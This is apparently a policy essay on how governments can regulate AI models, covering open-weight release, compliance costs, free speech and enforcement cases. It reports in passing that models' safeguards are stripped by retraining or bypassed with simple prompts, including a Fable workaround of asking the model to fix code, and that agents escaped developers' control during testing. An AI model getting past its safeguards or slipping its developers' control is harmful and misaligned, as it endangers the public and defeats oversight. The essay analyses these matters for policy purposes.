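### Sites, deployers and suppliers

A model-sharing site decides which models it distributes. Casper and colleagues report that people have shared thousands of language models retrained to remove their safeguards, and conclude that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI abuse images. A site can remove such models, and Australia's online safety standards already call for this for abuse material. Removal makes a model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies, and a site may not be able to tell what a model does without testing it.

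The deployer controls the product around the model: its standing instructions, its users and the tools the model can reach. The maker of a companion app therefore has real power over sexual content, but a supermarket with a hiring tool can't control whether the model is able to help someone make nerve agents. Changing a product may also leave a problem in the model untouched. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over its use of personal data and let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the data may have remained in the underlying model, which restrictions on the service couldn't change.

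Controls outside AI don't depend on which model an attacker used. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. As Koonin warned, AI can weaken this control. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past some screening software. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work as toxins.

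The drawback is that the burden falls on people other than the developer. When a new model makes hacking easier, hospitals and volunteer programmers have to repair their software faster, while the developer collects the subscription revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this drawback of their own proposal. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

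### How far behind are open-weight models?

OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because other people have copies of the weights. People were downloading them more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Anyone with a copy can switch off the model's filters, and can weaken its refusals by retraining it. A frontier rule can delay this problem for a new ability, but only until an open-weight model has that ability too.

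Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three to ten months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a closed model had reached on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months in early 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

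These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test, intentionally or not. The figures also measure the lag behind models on sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

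For hacking, the lag is somewhat longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI warned that the estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match the jump Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

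An open model came close to Mythos Preview about five months later, within the range that AISI had measured. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was out by September, can build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulations. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview appeared around then or shortly afterwards, so GLM-5.3 may still be the weaker of the two.

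*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model started from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which would also protect users from attacks made with closed models.

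### What the delay means for a frontier rule

If a law binds only frontier developers, its safeguards on a new ability last roughly three to seven months after release, until anyone can download a model with the same ability. How much this time helps depends on the harm. Software companies can fix many flaws in half a year, especially if the law gives defenders early access to the new model. A government can't build a vaccine industry in that time, but it could tighten the screening of DNA orders if the legislation were ready.

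The rule could protect people for longer if it also bound open-weight developers as they caught up. Compute thresholds are a poor way to identify these developers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and its estimates for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are lower. All three are below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the American states' 10^26. Newer open models may be larger, but a developer that follows others can apparently get within a few months of the frontier with much less compute. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly leave out open-weight models.

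The leading open-weight developers are also Chinese. If American laws had delayed every American open model and nothing else, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available about three months behind the frontier.

A threshold based on test results would work better. It could require any developer, regardless of compute, to test a model before publishing its weights if the model was likely to match the frontier of a year earlier. A year is reasonable because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within that time. An attacker can then run such a model without a data centre or an account with a provider.

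### The case for open release

Closing off open-weight models would have drawbacks. Mozilla points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, and keeps the recordings under the communities' control. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research.

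Open-weight models are also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. Attackers benefit from the lower price, but so do defenders with little money.

Stout, writing for the law and economics blog Truth on the Market in July 2026, defends open models using the least-cost avoider principle. He argues that the companies providing access to a model can often prevent harm at the lowest cost, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. His main example is the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot AI used disguised accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's Fable model and trained Kimi K3 on them. If the accusation is true, Stout argues, Anthropic failed to secure its service, and restricting open weights would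 reward the company for that failure.

He also doubts that restrictions would work, because anyone can copy a file of weights at almost no cost. He thinks a ban would mainly shield a few American companies from competition. He regards open models as part of the defence, since a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the OpenAI break-in supports this view. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that kind of argument overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can.

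Stout's principle is sound, but it doesn't support his conclusion. A company that provides access to a hosted model can watch for misuse every day, but once a model has been downloaded, nobody is providing access any more. The last parties able to prevent harm are the developer, before it publishes the weights, and the site that distributes them. For open-weight models, the principle therefore supports a duty on the developer before release, at least for low-burden measures such as filtering and testing.

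Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, warns that liability would leave general tools to big businesses. His warning applies especially to open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away earns no revenue from it to pay for insurance and cannot monitor its users. Full liability for what those users do with the model would probably end most free releases by small companies.

A duty to take specific steps is much less threatening. The law could list the steps and protect developers who follow them from lawsuits over later misuse. One option on Casper and colleagues' list is staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through a service it controls, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. The sixty-person company already runs a public chatbot on its model, so it could do this with a few weeks' delay. A student sharing a model for free has no such service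 and would need an exemption or some help.

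## Cost, free speech and enforcement

How much help a student or small company would need depends on what the duties cost. Officials have published cost estimates for rules on high-risk uses, but very little on the cost of rules for models.

### What compliance costs

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act assumed that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost the vendor €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. A deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

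Those figures leave out the cost of a quality management system, the set of written procedures that the Act requires of every high-risk vendor. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warned in 2021 that a small business might have to pay about €400,000, which is roughly the upper figure plus a year's maintenance. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had such procedures, and that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications were likely to be high-risk. Both sides were using the same study and differed mainly over how many companies would need a new system. A medical device maker almost certainly has a quality management system already, but a four-person company selling a CV-ranking tool probably doesn't.

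The most useful official figure for the cost of regulating models comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but never finalised. It would have required developers of models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters, to report regularly on their work and their safety tests. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. But the estimate covers only the reporting, and a trial with human volunteers could cost far more than the report that describes it.

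### One fixed cost, three developers

Suppose a law requires every developer of a general-purpose model to test for dangerous abilities, hire an outside evaluator and keep records, and that complying costs each developer €500,000 a year, whatever its size. The cost and the budgets in the table are invented for illustration.

| Developer | Yearly budget | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | €10 billion | 0.005% |
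| Company of sixty people | €12 million | 4.2% |
| University group | €1 million | 50% |

The large company would hardly notice. The sixty-person company might give up two or three engineers, and the university group would stop publishing models.

If a law on hiring tools cost each of 20,000 deployers €6,500 a year, the middle of the Commission's range for human oversight, the total would be €130 million, though no single business would pay much. A model rule that cost each developer €500,000 would total €5 million if it covered only ten large developers. It would have to cover 260 developers to cost as much as the hiring rule. If it covered a thousand small developers as well as the ten large ones, the total would pass €500 million.

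A graded rule avoids most of that expense. If the thousand small developers each spent €5,000 on a standard test and a registration form, they would pay €5 million in total, and the university group's share would fall to 0.5 per cent. The total therefore depends more on how widely the expensive duties apply than on whether the law regulates models or uses. These totals don't show which law is better value, because oversight of hiring tools protects job applicants but does nothing about pathogens.

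### Do model rules entrench large firms?

Each design favours different companies. Use-based rules favour developers, because their customers do most of the compliance work, and they favour large deployers over small ones. A frontier rule favours small developers, because it burdens only their biggest competitors. A heavy rule for every model favours large companies, which can spread a fixed cost over far more revenue.

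The best evidence on entrenchment comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which applies to businesses of every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 per cent for EU visitors. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

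This supports the worry about broad rules, including broad rules about uses, since the GDPR is closer to those than to a rule about models. It is poor evidence against a law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the expensive duties. Such a law could still help the largest companies if they wrote the standards that later entrants had to meet. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-run regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea. Zuckerberg's reported opposition suggests that regulation does not simply protect incumbents.

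### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a law that companies can afford to follow may still be unconstitutional. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from speaking or to make them speak, and some developers and advocates argue that publishing a model is a form of speech.

The best precedent for a free-speech challenge to AI rules comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. According to an essay in Lawfare, a district court held that the source code was as expressive as mathematical or musical notation, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that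 opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the case set a lasting precedent. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

The same argument can be made for weights. A file of weights is information, researchers publish it so that others can study it, and a licence to publish it closely resembles the permission that Bernstein needed. An opposing essay in Lawfare adds that a language model's weights reflect the statistical properties of the speech it was trained on, which links them to ordinary language.

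Bernstein's strongest argument was that a programmer can read source code and learn the author's idea from it. The analogy to weights is weakest on this point, because nobody reads 405 billion numbers and people mostly download weights to run them. Courts have also allowed governments to regulate what code does even when the code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order to take it off a website, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule against publishing weights that can guide someone through making a pathogen could be defended in the same way. No court seems to have decided the question for weights, but a complete exemption from regulation looks unlikely.

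Rules on what a model may write raise a separate First Amendment question. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounts that the first court to face this question was "not prepared" to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks that many outputs are protected, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the court's reasoning was contrary to law and logic. Even if they are right, courts could still uphold a duty to refuse some requests. In 1997 an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because the First Amendment doesn't always protect people who knowingly help with a crime. A duty to block a nerve agent recipe is therefore much more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to block "harmful"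 opinions.

### Disclosure and licensing

Most American model rules require companies to publish something, so they compel speech instead of restricting it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain three tests that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass.
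- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, a company can be made to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial interest, provided the burden isn't undue. Most laws pass.

The challenge to California's AB 2013 is the first real application of these tests to AI. The law requires developers of generative AI available to the public in California to publish a summary of their training data. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it comes close to binding every developer, though it requires only a short factual summary. xAI sued to block the law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First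 Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models, and he applied the intermediate test. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California's position and asked for a relaxed test in its brief, which Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises. The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

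The state frontier laws may be more vulnerable to free speech challenges than AB 2013. The same appeals court has blocked a California law that required online companies to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it made them give opinions about harm. SB 53 asks developers to assess catastrophic risk, which is also partly a matter of opinion. Sending the assessments to officials in confidence might not solve the problem, since the reports on children were not meant for the public either. A legislature would be safer asking for facts, such as which tests a company ran and what the model scored, which regulators could also compare more easily.

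Licensing is harder to defend if model weights are speech, because a licence is a prior restraint and courts presume prior restraints invalid. Courts uphold some of them if officials must decide quickly under clear standards and applicants can go to court. If weights are not speech, licensing a model raises few constitutional problems beyond those raised by approving a drug. To reduce the legal risk, a legislature could require licences only for running a commercial service, and require only testing before weights are published.

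### Rulings on rules about uses

Use-based laws have also faced First Amendment challenges. In September 2026, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign advertising law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The law required disclaimers on negative advertisements with AI-generated content, which the judge considered probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Political speech gets the strongest protection, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts would treat laws on AI hiring tools or weapons.

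xAI also challenged Minnesota's law against apps that undress people in photographs. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law was not narrowly tailored. But xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and in September the judge ruled against it largely for that reason, to the annoyance of Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), so the ruling leaves the free speech question open.

In April xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk decisions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists claims that the act compelled speech and regulated business in other states. The Justice Department joined the case. It argued that the act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but allowed some discrimination in favour of diversity. Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May, before any court had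 settled those claims. Regulating uses isn't enough to avoid the First Amendment, although requiring a supermarket to tell a job applicant why it rejected her is easier to defend than requiring labels on political satire.

### Whom a regulator can reach

Even if a law survives a court challenge, regulators still have to enforce it against developers. This is hardest when a foreign developer only publishes weights, and no regulator can recall the copies that people already have.

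The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* points out that China's home market would sustain the developers of Chinese open-weight models if the United States banned the models, and that many American firms rely on them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figure suggests that a ban would disrupt many American businesses.

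China has shown that a government can make many developers comply before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. This is probably the closest existing example of a rule that covers every model. It is also a tool of censorship, and because it applies only to public services, it did not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.2, which has weak safeguards.

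Seven hundred models would be a lot for the EU's small evaluation unit to handle. American states are trying to make up for a shortage of government evaluators by using outside ones. Illinois will require independent auditors, and Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California will soon begin designating and overseeing private organisations that verify AI risks. This saves on public salaries, but governments still need staff who can recognise a bad audit.

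Access matters at least as much as numbers. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but acknowledged more than 80 to the state's investigators. If the complaint is right, a regulator relying on published reports would have missed about two-thirds of them.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable

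When no law on AI models fits, governments use whatever powers they have. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States too, and Fortune (2026) reports that it covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

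The order was based on export control law. The department's powers come mainly from a 2018 statute on goods and technology that could threaten national security, and its rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known action of its kind under these powers. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the government had previously applied them to the chips used to train models, but not to a model.

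Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown officials how to get round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

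The department lifted the block on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safety protections. That month the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, then relaxed that restriction within weeks.

The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, which no frontier law in the American states allows. But because officials used export control, they had to restrict access by nationality, which has little to do with risk. A Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic lost access under the restriction, while an American criminal kept it. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the block also drove foreign customers towards open models, and they present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response. Z.ai must have begun training the model before the block, but it may well have chosen the release date and advertising in response.

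### Consumer law and public nuisance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

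The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress gave it in 1938. This power covers developers of any size and lets officials demand documents without waiting for an AI statute. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. A deception case also depends on what the company told its customers, so a developer that promises little about safety faces less legal risk than one that promises a lot and falls short.

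California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges unfair competition, including misleading claims about safety, and public nuisance, a very old type of claim against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

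The penalties would be modest unless the court counts many violations. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted once, and $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents in the attack counted. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. The outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. California's courts accepted a similar claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The main victim here was also a single company, which may weaken the claim.

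Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. PPC Land (2026) lists ten counts, among them negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Such lawsuits can compensate a victim or expose bad practice, but only after the harm has happened.

Ramzanali and Lenhart describe this reliance on old laws as "regulatory debt". They take the idea from software, where hurried patches make each later change harder. They argue that export controls were such a patch, and that the informal bargaining that followed was less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but want Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection. They are not persuaded by Hassabis's proposed industry-run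 regulator, because the stockbrokers' body he would copy works under federal securities laws and a government agency that approves its actions.

Their diagnosis fits the Fable case very well but California's suit less well, since a general duty not to mislead the public is useful because it covers products that legislators didn't foresee. Their remedy would take years, and an agency with so many jobs could easily neglect the testing of dangerous models. Congress could create a narrow power to block a release, subject to written reasons and a quick appeal, much sooner than it could build the agency.

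### Will federal law override the states?

Nearly all the American laws written for AI are state laws, and the Trump administration wants to override many of them. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law by statute, and an agency can do so if a statute authorizes it, but a president can't do it by order alone. Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked agencies to look for other ways to discourage them. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the Colorado case as the administration's first such move in court. EPIC, the privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

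The most developed bill is Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026, which Congress has not passed. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and in return require audits of the largest laboratories twice a year, more often than Illinois will. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

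Under the draft, whether a state law survives would depend on whether it regulates models or their use. SB 53 is plainly about development, and Colorado's law on hiring decisions is mostly about use. AB 2013 and Minnesota's law on undressing apps are harder to classify, because AB 2013 requires companies to tell customers what went into a product and Minnesota's law may force a company to retrain its model. Companies would have good reason to argue that any law they disliked was about development.

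Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, so a bill that only removes state protections is unlikely to pass. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that new AI legislation would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a federal law will probably need a bargain in which the states lose some powers and the largest developers accept binding duties. Until then, the state laws stand except where a court blocks them.
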